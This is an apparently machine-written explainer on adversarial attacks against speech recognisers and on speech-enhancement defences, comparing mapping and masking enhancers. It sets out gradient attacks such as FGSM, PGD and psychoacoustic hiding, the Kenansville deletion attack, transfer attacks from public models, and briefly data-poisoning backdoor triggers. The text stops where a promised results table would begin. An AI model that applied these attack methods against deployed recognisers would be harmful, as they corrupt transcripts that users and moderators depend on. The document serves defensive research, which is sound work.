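# Speech enhancement as a defence against adversarial perturbations on speech recognisers: mapping and masking

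## How does a faint perturbation change a transcript, and why try to clean it off?

In automatic speech recognition (ASR), a computer converts recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, in-car controls and transcription services use it. Almost all modern recognisers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that engineers tune on many hours of transcribed speech. A recogniser that makes few mistakes on ordinary recordings can still fail badly on one that contains an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the audio computed to make the recogniser err. A listener may hear the change as a faint hiss or not notice it.

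Speech enhancement models, which come from a separate branch of audio engineering, take degraded speech and estimate the clean speech. Many adversarial perturbations amount to a little added noise, so several research groups have placed an enhancement model in front of a recogniser to remove them. Most of their trials date from 2020 to 2022, but recognisers are still vulnerable. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked recognisers adapted to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from public models such as OpenAI's Whisper. These recognisers made on average 16.4 errors per hundred words without an attack, and 92.6 with a perturbation at least 27 decibels quieter than the speech.

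### From waveform to text, and back

A digital recording is a waveform, a long list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of sound. Most recognisers first convert the waveform into a more compact description. Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, call log-mel features arguably the most common choice.

The first step is the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and expresses each frame as a sum of waves at fixed frequencies. A frame lasts 25 milliseconds and the next one starts 10 milliseconds later, so at 16,000 samples per second each frame holds 400 samples. *FireRedASR2S* (2026), which describes a current industrial recogniser, gives the same settings. For frame τ and frequency k the transform is

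X(τ, k) = Σₙ w(n) · x(τ, n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

where x(τ, n) is the n-th of the N samples in the frame and w(n) is a window, a fixed set of weights. Each combination of frame and frequency is a time-frequency bin, and it holds one complex number. The magnitude of that number gives the strength of the wave in that frame, and its angle, the phase, gives the wave's position in its cycle.

Next the recogniser squares the magnitudes, which throws the phase away, and pools them into 80 bands on the mel scale, a frequency scale modelled on human hearing. The pooling uses overlapping triangular filters, as *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) sets out for Whisper. A logarithm then compresses the range:

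S(τ, m) = log Σₖ Mₘ(k) · |X(τ, k)|²

with Mₘ(k) the weight of frequency k in band m. A neural network turns this grid of features into text. In one common design the network outputs a probability for every character in every frame, and a decoding step merges repeats and drops blanks. In another, which Whisper uses, the network produces the text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the pieces before it.

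Every step in this chain has a derivative, which an attacker can exploit. Training measures the recogniser's error with a number called the loss, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly (the gradient), and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and calculates the gradient with respect to the audio instead. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) gives the derivative of each step of feature extraction. The derivative is w(n) for the window, a fixed coefficient for the Fourier transform, twice the real and imaginary parts for the squared magnitude, and one divided by the input for the logarithm. Multiplying these by the network's derivatives, following the chain rule, gives one number for each sample of the waveform, whose sign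 shows whether raising that sample would raise or lower the loss.

The logarithm makes quiet parts of the spectrum especially sensitive. Adding energy e to a band that already holds energy E shifts the feature by log(1 + e/E). The shift is about 0.69 when the two energies are equal and about 0.01 when E is a hundred times e.

### How small is small?

The usual notation for an attacked recording is x' = x + δ, where x is the original waveform and δ the perturbation. Attackers limit δ in one of two ways. The L∞ bound, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, means that no single sample may change by more than ε. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the overall strength of speech and perturbation, in decibels:

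SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

Here ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. At 20 dB the speech is ten times as large as the perturbation in amplitude, and at 40 dB a hundred times. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) estimate that noise does not disturb comprehension down to roughly 20 dB and is imperceptible at 30 to 40 dB, but they warn that human hearing does not follow such formulas closely. Either of the two limits can be converted into the other. Nafez and colleagues converted their 27 dB limit into an L∞ bound by setting ε to the square root of P/10^2.7, where P is the mean power of the speech. That allows each sample to move by about 4.5 per cent of the speech's root-mean-square level.

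A faint perturbation can have a large effect because its small effects on many samples add up. For small perturbations, the change in the loss is approximately the sum, over all samples, of gradient times perturbation. Within an L∞ bound, the attacker gains most by moving every sample by the full ε in the direction that helps the attack, which changes the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Five seconds of speech at 16 kHz contain 80,000 samples, so 80,000 tiny contributions add up. In random noise of the same size, most of them would cancel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed this linear explanation for image classifiers.

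### What the attacker wants, and how to count it

A targeted attack tries to make the recogniser output a phrase chosen by the attacker, while an untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong transcript. Researchers score both with the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript divided by the number of words in a reference text. Insertions can push the WER above 100 per cent.

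Suppose somebody says "please close the front door", the attacker wants "please open the front door", and the recogniser outputs "please open the front floor". Two of the five words differ from what was said, but only one differs from what the attacker wanted. Studies of defences need both comparisons, plus a third for unattacked speech.

| Measure | Speech | Reference text | In the example | A defence should |
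|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign WER | unattacked | what the speaker said | 0/5 if the recogniser makes no mistake | keep it low |
| Ground-truth WER | attacked | what the speaker said | 2/5 = 40% | lower it |
| Target WER | attacked | the attacker's phrase | 1/5 = 20% | raise it |

A defence can succeed on one measure and fail on another. One that turned the attacked transcript into gibberish would sharply raise the target WER and block the attacker's command, but the speaker's words would still be lost.

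Early researchers had little interest in untargeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, thought that misspelling a word or two would be of little use to an adversary. Nafez and colleagues disagree, because someone who wants to escape content moderation, keyword search or audit logging only needs the transcript to be useless. Their results also go well beyond misspellings. In one example, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit and a thank-you to viewers, which was fluent text with no outward sign of an error.

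### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the straight-line argument literally. For a target phrase t, a recogniser f and a loss L, it makes one step:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), t))

The minus sign lowers the loss on the attacker's phrase. For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces t with the true transcript and the minus with a plus, which pushes the recogniser away from the right answer. The method is fast, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it was never meant to find the smallest perturbation that works.

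Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale and recomputes the gradient each time. Starting from δ = 0, it applies

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), t)))

where the gradient is with respect to δ, α is the step size, and clip cuts every entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε. PGD-n means n such steps, and FGSM is the special case of one step with α = ε.

Attacks do much more damage when they take more steps. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) ran targeted attacks on an undefended recogniser with 100 utterances from LibriSpeech, a corpus of read audiobooks. Without an attack, the WER was 4.53 per cent. With ε = 0.01, FGSM raised the ground-truth WER to only 11.56 per cent, while PGD-7 raised it to 63.63 and PGD-500 to 97.81. The target WER stayed above 90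 per cent for FGSM and PGD-7, so they spoiled the transcript without producing the attacker's phrase, but it fell to 40.71 per cent for PGD-500. A defence tested only against FGSM or a few PGD steps has therefore been tested only against weak attacks.

Carlini and Wagner had already attacked DeepSpeech, an end-to-end recogniser, by following the gradient through the whole model to the raw audio samples. They penalised the size of δ alongside the loss and tightened the limit on loudness whenever the attack succeeded. They chose ten wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings, and DeepSpeech transcribed the chosen phrase every time. The perturbation's peak was on average 31 dB below that of the original audio, which they compare to the difference in loudness between a quiet room and a person talking. Each example took about an hour to produce on a single graphics processor.

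### Hiding the perturbation under the speech

People could still hear many of these perturbations. An L∞ bound applies the same limit to every sample, but the ear is not equally sensitive to every change. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. Hearing researchers call this auditory masking, which is unrelated to the masking models used in speech enhancement. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard sounds that listeners would not hear, and psychoacoustic hiding uses it to put perturbations where the recording masks them.

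Schönherr and colleagues computed a hearing threshold for every time-frequency bin of the original audio and scaled the gradient in each bin by the room left under that threshold. Their attack on Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser, succeeded in up to 98 per cent of cases, and none of their test listeners could make out the hidden phrase. The attack was less accurate when the perturbation had to stay within the threshold. With speech as the carrier and 1,000 steps, the word error rate measured against the target phrase was 5 per cent when the perturbation could exceed the threshold by 40 dB, and 129 per cent when it could not exceed it at all.

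In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) made perturbations harder to hear by splitting the attack into two stages. First they found a small perturbation with clipped gradient steps, as in PGD. Then they dropped the L∞ bound and minimised the recogniser's loss plus a penalty on every bin where the perturbation rose above the hearing threshold. They increased the penalty's weight while the attack kept working and reduced it when the attack failed. Lingvo, a strong recogniser at the time, output all 1,000 target sentences exactly. In a listening test, people reported noise in 23 per cent of these recordings and 19 per cent of the untouched ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They reported noise in 66 per cent of Carlini and Wagner's examples.

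Such a perturbation lies close in frequency to the loudest parts of the speech, so silencing the bins that contain no speech would leave much of the perturbation in place.

These attacks are also easily disrupted. When Qin and colleagues added simulated room echo, the success rate of their inaudible examples dropped to zero, and the versions they hardened against echo were audible to most listeners. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, reports that attacks built to survive a loudspeaker and a microphone are still typically detectable by ear. So the faintest perturbations are mainly a danger when audio reaches the recogniser as a file or a stream.

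### Taking sound away

The Kenansville attack needs no gradient. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, named it after the Florida town that a recogniser transcribed when given altered audio of the words "no evil". They hypothesised that recognisers rely on parts of speech that people do not need. The attack splits the audio into frequency components, sets those below a threshold to zero, rebuilds the waveform from the rest and sends it to the recogniser. A binary search raises the threshold if the transcript is still right and lowers it if the transcript is wrong, to preserve sound quality, and finds a workable value in fewer than 15 queries. The attack is untargeted, meaning that the attacker cannot choose the output.

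The result still fits the formula x' = x + δ, with δ equal to minus the deleted components, but to undo this attack an enhancer has to restore missing sound rather than remove added sound. *Attacks as Defenses* (2022) attributes the effect on recognisers to the fact that natural recordings do not contain frequencies of exactly zero intensity. The logarithm in the features presumably strengthens the effect, since it turns a band with almost no energy into a large negative number.

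It is unclear how dangerous the Kenansville attack still is. In *Perceptual-Based Deep-Learning Denoiser as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems*, Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021) found that it raised the WER of a version of DeepSpeech from 9.92 to 27.69 per cent at 20 dB. Olivier and Raj tried it on seven newer models and found little effect above 20 dB; below that level, people easily hear the damage. They add that the original trials may have used poorer recordings that were already harder to recognise. A defence tested only on Kenansville has therefore faced one of the easier attacks.

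### What the attacker knows

At one extreme, the attacker knows nothing about the recogniser and can at most send it audio and read the transcripts. Kenansville works under these conditions. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the recogniser's parameters and can compute gradients through it. Attackers also differ in whether they know about any defence placed in front of the recogniser. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested both cases, with one attacker computing gradients through the recogniser alone and the other through the defence and recogniser together. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence, called an adaptive attack, is the hardest test of a defence.

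Keeping a recogniser's parameters secret protects it less than it used to. An attacker can compute a perturbation on one recogniser and play it to another, though for a long time such transfer mostly failed in speech. At 25 dB, Olivier and Raj found that PGD perturbations computed on one conventional model left an unrelated one with a WER of only 14 per cent. Between two recognisers fine-tuned from the same pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model, however, the WER reached 80 per cent or more. Nafez and colleagues exploit this weakness without access to the private recogniser, using only the public model from which its owner started, and raise the WER from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent. Transfer between unrelated systems is still difficult, and attackers are looking for ways around this. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters learned features of the speech and then synthesises a new waveform from them, so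 that the change no longer takes the form of added noise.

### An enhancer in front of the recogniser

One defence is to retrain the recogniser on attacked speech. This helps to a degree, but it takes time and computing power for every recogniser and tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary speech. Abdullah and colleagues found that it made their models slightly more robust but significantly less accurate. A company that buys its recogniser may also be unable to retrain it.

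An enhancer g processes the perturbed speech x' first, so the recogniser f receives g(x'), an estimate of the original speech. Sreeram and colleagues stressed that their denoiser does not depend on the recogniser, so an operator can add it to an existing system without retraining anything downstream. An enhancer can estimate the clean signal directly (mapping) or output gains that scale the input (masking).

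Speech enhancers learn to remove noise such as traffic, fans and other people's voices, which does not change in response to the enhancer. An adversarial perturbation is computed from the recogniser's own gradient, and a residue too faint to matter to a listener may still affect the transcript. Nafez and colleagues put CleanUNet, a standard speech denoiser, in front of a fine-tuned Whisper model and tested it on attacks made without knowledge of the denoiser. The WER fell from 86.7 to 64.2 per cent in Polish and from 83.6 to 62.5 in Portuguese, which still left the transcripts unusable. Conventional retraining on attacked speech lowered it to 44.0 and 42.9, and their own retraining method to 24.2 and 21.7.

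An enhancer can be trained on adversarial perturbations themselves, but it is a neural network and so has a gradient. Joshi and colleagues point out that an attacker who has the enhancer's parameters can treat the enhancer and recogniser as one longer network and compute a perturbation that survives the cleaning.

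## How do mapping and masking differ?

An enhancement model that works on the spectrogram receives the STFT of the incoming audio and outputs an estimate of the STFT of the clean speech. In what follows, Y is the incoming spectrogram, S the clean one and Ŝ the estimate, so S no longer stands for the recogniser's log-mel features. The STFT of a sum is the sum of the STFTs, so in attacked speech every bin obeys

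Y = S + δ

where δ is now the perturbation's complex number in that bin. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, define the two kinds of enhancer as follows:

mapping: Ŝ = d(Y)

masking: Ŝ = M(Y) ⊙ Y

Both d and M are neural networks that take the whole spectrogram as input, and ⊙ multiplies bin by bin. A mapping network outputs the speech itself, while a masking network outputs one gain for each bin, which is applied to the sound already in the input.

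In theory, the two forms overlap almost completely, because dividing a mapping's output by Y gives a mask wherever Y is not zero. The differences come from the limits that engineers put on the gains, from bins where Y is zero or nearly so, and from how hard it is to leave the audio unchanged. A masking network can pass its input through unchanged by outputting 1 everywhere, whereas a mapping network has to rebuild the entire utterance, nearly all of which needs no repair when the perturbation is 20 to 40 dB below the speech.

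### From on-off masks to complex ones

The oldest training target for masking networks is the ideal binary mask. Wang and Chen (2017), in *Supervised Speech Separation Based on Deep Learning*, define it as

IBM(τ, k) = 1 if SNR(τ, k) > LC, and 0 otherwise

where SNR(τ, k) compares speech and noise within one bin and LC, the local criterion, is a threshold in decibels. The mask is "ideal" because nobody can compute it without having the speech and the noise separately. During training that is no obstacle, since engineers mix the two themselves. The network learns to predict the mask from the mixture alone, which amounts to sorting bins into speech and noise, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy that classifiers use.

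The ideal ratio mask replaces the switch with a gain between 0 and 1:

IRM = ( |S|² / (|S|² + |N|²) )^β

Here N is the noise (δ for attacked speech), and β is usually 0.5. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the predicted mask and the ideal one. Where the speech is 27 dB stronger than the perturbation, the formula gives a gain of 0.999.

The related spectral magnitude mask, |S|/|Y|, restores the exact magnitude of the clean speech. It exceeds 1 when speech and noise partly cancel, leaving |Y| smaller than |S|. All three masks are real and non-negative, so they change only the magnitude of Y, and the output keeps the phase of the input.

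The complex ideal ratio mask removes that restriction:

cIRM = S / Y = S · Y* / |Y|²

where Y* is Y with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. *Decoupling Magnitude and Phase Estimation with Deep ResUNet for Music Source Separation* (2021) splits the multiplication into two operations. The mask's magnitude scales the bin and the mask's angle rotates it. Multiplying Y by this mask gives back S exactly, but the ideal values have no upper limit, and networks learn unbounded targets poorly. Engineers therefore compress or cap them. Makarov and colleagues pass each of the mask's two parts through 2 · tanh, which keeps both between −2 and 2 and the overall gain below about 2.83.

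Mapping networks also differ in whether they estimate phase. Many older ones predict only the magnitude |S|, usually on a logarithmic scale, and use the input's phase to rebuild the waveform, so they correct phase errors no better than a ratio mask does. Newer ones predict the real and imaginary parts of S, or the waveform.

For a masking network the engineer has a further choice, which *Complex ratio masking for singing voice separation* (2020) sets out: the loss can compare the predicted mask with the ideal mask, or the masked spectrogram with the clean one. The two losses differ more than they seem to, since

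|M·Y − S|² = |Y|² · |M − S/Y|²

so the second loss is the first one weighted by the energy of the bin. Errors in quiet bins then cost almost nothing during training, although a recogniser with log-mel features is most sensitive there. That is a consequence of the algebra and not a measured weakness of any defence. Wang and Chen report that for ordinary noise the best results came from using both losses in turn, first on the mask and then on the output.

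### Outside the spectrogram

The distinction also applies to networks that work without an STFT. Demucs, first built to separate the instruments in a piece of music, is a mapping network because it generates the output waveform directly instead of multiplying the input by a gain. *Real Time Speech Enhancement in the Waveform Domain* (Défossez, Synnaeve and Adi, 2020) adapts it into a speech enhancer fast enough to run live on a laptop. Five encoder layers slide learned filters along the samples, each producing a shorter sequence of richer features. An LSTM, a network with a memory that runs along the sequence, processes these features, and five decoder layers expand the result back into samples. Skip connections pass the output of each encoder layer straight to the matching decoder layer, so fine detail can bypass the layers in between.

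Demucs is trained to minimise the average absolute difference between the enhanced and clean waveforms. For one of their two datasets, Défossez and colleagues added a loss on STFT magnitudes at three resolutions. The waveform loss penalises phase errors, so the network learns phase without representing it explicitly. They also tried mixing a little of the noisy input back into the output, and listeners preferred a mix with 5 per cent noisy input. In a defence, this mixing would let 5 per cent of the perturbation back in, 26 dB below its original level.

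Conv-TasNet is a masking network that never computes an STFT. Its encoder is a bank of learned filters, its decoder turns the filter outputs back into a waveform, and between them a separate network predicts the gains:

E = Enc(y), ŝ = Dec(M(E) ⊙ E)

with y the incoming waveform and ŝ the estimate of the clean one. As *Sampling-Frequency-Independent Audio Source Separation Using Convolution Layer Based on Impulse Invariant Method* (2021) puts it, the encoder and decoder imitate a time-frequency transform and its inverse. The time scale is much finer, though. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *AdvEst*, used Conv-TasNet to estimate perturbations in attacks on speaker identification, with 128 filters that each covered 16 samples, or one millisecond, and moved forward by 8 samples at a time. At that scale a filter's output depends on where the wave stands in its cycle. Real-valued gains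 on such outputs can therefore shift the phase of the result, which real-valued gains on an STFT cannot do.

### Three bins, worked by hand

The numbers below are for a single bin, where the consequences for a defence are easiest to follow. They are calculated from the definitions, not measured, and give the error |Ŝ − S| that remains when each method makes the best prediction its form allows. A trained network will not reach this best case.

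| Method | Loud speech: S = 4, δ = 0.4j | Near-silence: S = 0.01, δ = 0.4 | Emptied bin: S = 4, δ = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No processing | 0.400 | 0.400 | 4 |
| Binary mask, threshold 0 dB | 0.400 | 0.010 | 4 |
| Ratio mask, β = 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.0002 | 4 |
| Spectral magnitude mask | 0.399 | 0 | 4 |
| Complex ratio mask | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mapping to a complex spectrogram | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When speech is loud, a bin might contain speech of value 4 and a perturbation of 0.4j, which is 20 dB weaker and at right angles to the speech (j is the imaginary unit). Their sum, 4 + 0.4j, has a magnitude of 4.02 and a phase error of 5.7 degrees. A perfect magnitude mask reduces the magnitude to 4 but leaves the phase unchanged, so the error falls only from 0.4 to 0.399. No real-valued gain can reduce it below 0.398. The complex mask 0.990 − 0.099j also corrects the phase, which removes the whole error. A mapping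 network that predicts complex values can do the same.

This failure is less serious than it looks for a recogniser with log-mel features, because those features are computed from the squared magnitude, which is exactly right after masking. The perturbation had also barely changed them before masking, since it raised the bin's energy from 16 to 16.16 and its logarithm by 0.01. If the same perturbation of 0.4 had been in phase with the speech, the logarithm would have risen by 0.19, and a magnitude mask of 4/4.4 would have removed the perturbation completely. Within a single frame, a magnitude mask therefore fails to remove only the part of the perturbation that affects log-mel features least.

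The error can come back when the enhancer rebuilds a waveform, which it must do to work with any recogniser. The enhancer converts each frame to samples and adds the overlapping frames together, and the recogniser then cuts the result into its own frames. Each of the recogniser's bins is a weighted sum of several of the enhancer's bins, and the magnitude of that sum depends on their phases. Two contributions of magnitude 4 that are off by 5.7 degrees in opposite directions add up to 7.96 instead of 8. This makes the log energy 0.01 too low, a shift as large as the one the perturbation originally caused. Recognisers that take the raw waveform as input, such as wav2vec 2.0, never discard the phase.

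Some experimental evidence suggests that phase errors affect the transcript. *AdVerb* (2023) describes a model that removes room echo from speech using a picture of the room. Replacing the model's complex mask with an ordinary ratio mask raised the recogniser's WER from 3.54 to 4.12 per cent. However, echo disturbs phase far more than a faint adversarial perturbation does, so the size of this effect does not apply to such perturbations.

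A complex mask or a mapping only helps here if its error is smaller than the perturbation. The error must stay below 10 per cent of the speech in the bin when the speech is 20 dB above the perturbation, below 4.5 per cent at 27 dB and below 1 per cent at 40 dB. Replacing the perturbation with a larger error may still be worthwhile, because the enhancer's errors, unlike the perturbation, were not computed to mislead the recogniser.

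In near-silence, the bin holds almost nothing but perturbation, which badly distorts the features by making the log energy 7.4 too high. Any gain close to zero removes the perturbation, and even the crude binary mask leaves an error of only 0.01. Phase hardly matters because the bin contains so little speech.

However, gain errors matter more in the logarithm than in the waveform. A predicted gain of 0.05, about twice the ideal, leaves an inaudible residue but makes the log energy 1.4 too high. A gain of exactly zero sends the logarithm towards minus infinity unless the recogniser sets a floor. Pooling reduces both effects because a mel band usually sums several bins.

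An attacker can also delete speech, as the Kenansville attack does. If a bin's value Y is reduced to zero, no mask can restore it, because M · Y is zero for every finite M, real or complex. If the value falls from 4 to 0.04, restoring it requires a gain of 100. A ratio mask has a maximum gain of 1, so it can't raise the value above 0.04, while the capped complex mask of Makarov and colleagues could raise it to about 0.11.

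A mapping network has no such limit. It can infer from the neighbouring frames and frequencies that something is missing and fill the gap with a plausible value, but that value can be wrong. The first consonants of "sin" and "fin" differ mainly at high frequencies. If an attacker has removed those frequencies, the network may well restore the wrong consonant clearly enough for the recogniser to transcribe it.

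Conv-TasNet falls somewhere between the two. Its one-millisecond filters cannot separate frequencies much less than 1,000 Hz apart, so deleting a narrow band from the input does not set any of its features to zero. Its gains change every half millisecond, which can also create frequencies that the input lacked. It would have nothing to scale only where the input was completely silent.

### When speech and perturbation share a bin

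Ordinary masks work best where speech and perturbation occupy different bins. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2024) uses that assumption to defend against a different threat, the backdoor attack. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a recogniser's training data so that the trained model behaves normally until the input contains a particular trigger sound, and then outputs a label the attacker chose. Xin and Lv argue that speech fills only a small part of the time-frequency plane and that attackers prefer to put triggers in bands away from it.

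SpeechGuard first flags suspicious recordings and then cleans them. To clean a recording, a small network with three hidden layers takes five neighbouring frames at a time and predicts a binary mask. SpeechGuard multiplies the magnitudes by this mask and resynthesises the audio using the input's phase. Xin and Lv tested it on models that recognise ten spoken commands or ten digits, so the results concern keyword spotting, not full transcription. Before cleaning, at least 97 per cent of the recordings containing the trigger produced the attacker's label in every test; after cleaning, under 10 per cent did.

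Accuracy on the cleaned recordings depended on the trigger. On the command task, one of the two models recognised 94 per cent of them correctly when the trigger was a 6 kHz pulse, 87 per cent when it was environmental noise such as a whistle, and 61 per cent when it was random noise. The other model's results were within about a point. Random noise spreads over the whole spectrum, so a mask that removes it also removes a good deal of speech. The mask trained on random noise also lowered the first model's accuracy on untriggered commands, from 97 to 60 per cent.

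Xin and Lv also compared binary masks with ratio masks, and the binary masks worked better. A ratio mask keeps more of the speech but only weakens the trigger, and the model still responded to what was left. An adversarial perturbation could plausibly survive a ratio mask in the same way, though they did not test any.

Contrary to SpeechGuard's assumption about attackers, psychoacoustic hiding puts much of the perturbation into bins that the speech dominates. In those bins an ideal ratio mask is close to 1. Where the speech is 20 dB stronger, the mask multiplies the perturbation by 0.995, which lowers it by only 0.04 dB. A binary mask either leaves such a bin unchanged or deletes the speech along with the perturbation. A complex mask could still help, but only by estimating the right rotation to within a few degrees. Going by the definitions, a ratio mask should therefore do better against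 plain PGD under an L∞ bound than against a psychoacoustically hidden attack, because plain PGD isn't constrained to stay under the speech and leaves some of its energy in quiet bins.

### How the two compared on ordinary noise

Researchers compared mapping and masking for years before anyone proposed either as a defence. Most of these comparisons used two automatic scores, PESQ and STOI. PESQ predicts how listeners will rate the sound quality, from −0.5 to 4.5, and STOI predicts how intelligible the speech is, from 0 to 1.

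Wang and Chen describe a comparison in which one fixed network learned each target in turn, and masks scored higher on predicted intelligibility. Their explanation is that the clean magnitude spectrum is the same whatever the noise, so a mapping network has to send many different inputs to one output, whereas the ideal mask changes with the noise. They also mention a later study that found masks better only when the noise was fairly weak.

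In 2020 Nossier, Wall and colleagues made the same comparison with four networks in *Mapping and Masking Targets Comparison*. Each network learned to predict the clean magnitude spectrogram, the ratio mask or the spectral magnitude mask from speech mixed with noise of equal strength. Masks gave higher average STOI than mapping in all four networks, though in the best one, a convolutional autoencoder, the difference was only 0.83 to 0.82. No target was best on every measure. The mildest noise in their tests, 20 dB below the speech, is the closest to an adversarial perturbation. At that level, mapping with the simplest network made the speech worse, lowering PESQ from 2.92 to 2.41, while a spectral magnitude mask improved it slightly, to 3.04. That fits the argument that masking makes it easy to leave good audio unchanged.

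The ranking did not hold on other recordings. On LibriSpeech, which was not used in training, the convolutional autoencoder scored an STOI of 0.86 with mapping. With either mask it scored 0.67, well below the 0.82 of the untreated audio. A plain convolutional network scored 0.72 with mapping and 0.84 with both masks. Nossier and colleagues concluded that autoencoders generalise better with mapping, but mapping and masking each scored below the untreated audio in one of the two networks, so the results do not clearly favour either in general.

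Quality scores are also poor predictors of transcription accuracy. Shi's *Speech Enhancement Using Spectrogram Feature Fusion for Noise Robust Speech Recognition* compared mapping and masking on noisy Mandarin speech. With a recogniser trained on clean speech, 39.3 per cent of characters were wrong after mapping and 60.3 per cent after masking. When Shi trained the enhancer and recogniser together to reduce recognition errors, masking did better, with 18.3 per cent wrong against 20.5 for mapping. Mapping recovered the spectrum better below about 1,400 Hz and masking above it. Shi attributes this to the training loss, saying that low frequencies carry most of the energy in speech and so dominate what a mapping network learns.

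Demucs helped a recogniser that had not been retrained. Défossez and colleagues added noise to LibriSpeech and found that enhancement cut the WER from 12.0 to 6.9 per cent when the noise was as strong as the speech, and from 3.3 to 2.9 per cent when it was 30 dB below the speech. The second result is a weak test of a defence, because ordinary noise that faint raised the WER by only 1.2 points, while an adversarial perturbation of similar strength can make the recogniser get nearly every word wrong.

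## How are enhancement models trained to remove adversarial perturbations?

Mapping and masking models both learn from pairs of recordings, each made up of a clean recording and a degraded version of it. Training adjusts the model until its output for the degraded version is close to the clean recording. An engineer using such a model as a defence has to choose what kind of degradation to include in the pairs and how the loss should measure the degradation that remains in the output.

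### Ordinary noise or stored attacks

Training data made with ordinary noise is easy to produce. The engineer adds recorded or synthetic noise to clean speech at a chosen SNR, and can make any number of noisy and clean pairs without a recogniser. Enhancers meant for everyday use are trained on fairly loud noise, but for a defence the engineer can lower the noise to the level of a perturbation. Sreeram and colleagues added white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, and pink noise, which is stronger at low ones, at five levels between 18 and 30 dB below the speech.

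Even when noise is at the right level, the most important difference from an adversarial perturbation is that it does not follow the recogniser's gradient. To make training pairs closer to real attacks, the engineer can attack clean recordings and train the enhancer to turn each result back into its original. This takes much longer than adding noise. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, report that their attack needs about 22 seconds of computing for each second of audio, so attacking an hour of training speech would take about 22 hours.

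Each stored attack also depends on the recogniser, the attack algorithm and the size limit ε, and the engineer computes it before the enhancer exists. An attacker can later compute new perturbations with the enhancer in place, so some researchers recompute the attacks throughout training. When an attack resynthesises the speech, as in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the output may differ from the original at every sample for reasons unrelated to the attack, and a loss that compares waveforms would penalise those differences too.

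### What the loss measures

Write s for the clean waveform and ŝ for the enhancer's output. The simplest common loss is the L1 loss, which adds up the absolute differences between samples:

L1 = ‖s − ŝ‖₁

L1 loss is a weak training objective for a defence because an attacked recording is already very close to its original. If the perturbation is 27 dB below the speech, an enhancer that copies its input unchanged has a small loss but provides no protection.

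The STFT loss compares spectrograms instead. It has two terms, with S and Ŝ standing for the STFTs of s and ŝ:

L_sc = ‖ |S| − |Ŝ| ‖_F / ‖ |S| ‖_F

L_mag = (1/T) · ‖ log|S| − log|Ŝ| ‖₁

The subscript F means the square root of the sum of squares over all bins, and T adjusts for the length of the recording. L_sc, the spectral convergence term, depends mostly on large absolute errors. L_mag, the log-magnitude term, depends on relative errors, so it gives quiet bins much more weight. If the enhancer leaves an error of 0.4 in a loud bin with a clean magnitude of 4 and in a nearly silent bin with a clean magnitude of 0.01, the two errors count equally in L_sc. In L_mag, the loud bin contributes log(4.4/4), about 0.1, and the quiet one log(0.41/0.01), about 3.7. Since most recognisers also take the logarithm of spectral energy, L_mag is closer to what the recogniser receives. Neither term measures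 phase error.

A single STFT can't be highly precise in both time and frequency, so researchers usually compute the loss at several resolutions and add the results. Sreeram and colleagues used windows of 240, 600 and 1,200 samples (15, 37.5 and 75 milliseconds at 16 kHz).

They added a third loss based on human hearing. Other researchers had asked listeners whether pairs of slightly different recordings sounded the same, and had trained a network F to reproduce the answers. The perceptual distance compares the internal activations of that network for the two waveforms:

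D = ‖F(s) − F(ŝ)‖₁

Training leaves F fixed and only uses its gradient to adjust the enhancer. Sreeram and colleagues tried several combinations of weights and settled on 0.45 each for L1, the STFT loss and D. They argue that an output closer to the original in human perception will also resist perturbations that people can't hear. But if listeners can't hear a perturbation, a good model of their hearing should return a distance near zero between the perturbed and original speech even before enhancement, so the loss would do almost nothing to train the enhancer to remove it. The argument works better for attacks that audibly damage the speech.

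### Noise training against deleted sound

Sreeram and colleagues tested their denoiser on an attack of that kind, Kenansville, which deletes the weaker frequency components. They started from the public version of Demucs, the waveform mapping network, which its developers had trained for 400 passes through two collections of noisy speech. They fine-tuned it for 10 more passes on 11,572 recordings from 28 speakers, with the white and pink noise added. The recogniser was a version of DeepSpeech, which they left unaltered, and the test speech was LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, about five hours from 40 speakers. The figures are ground-truth WER in per cent, with the benign WER in the last row.

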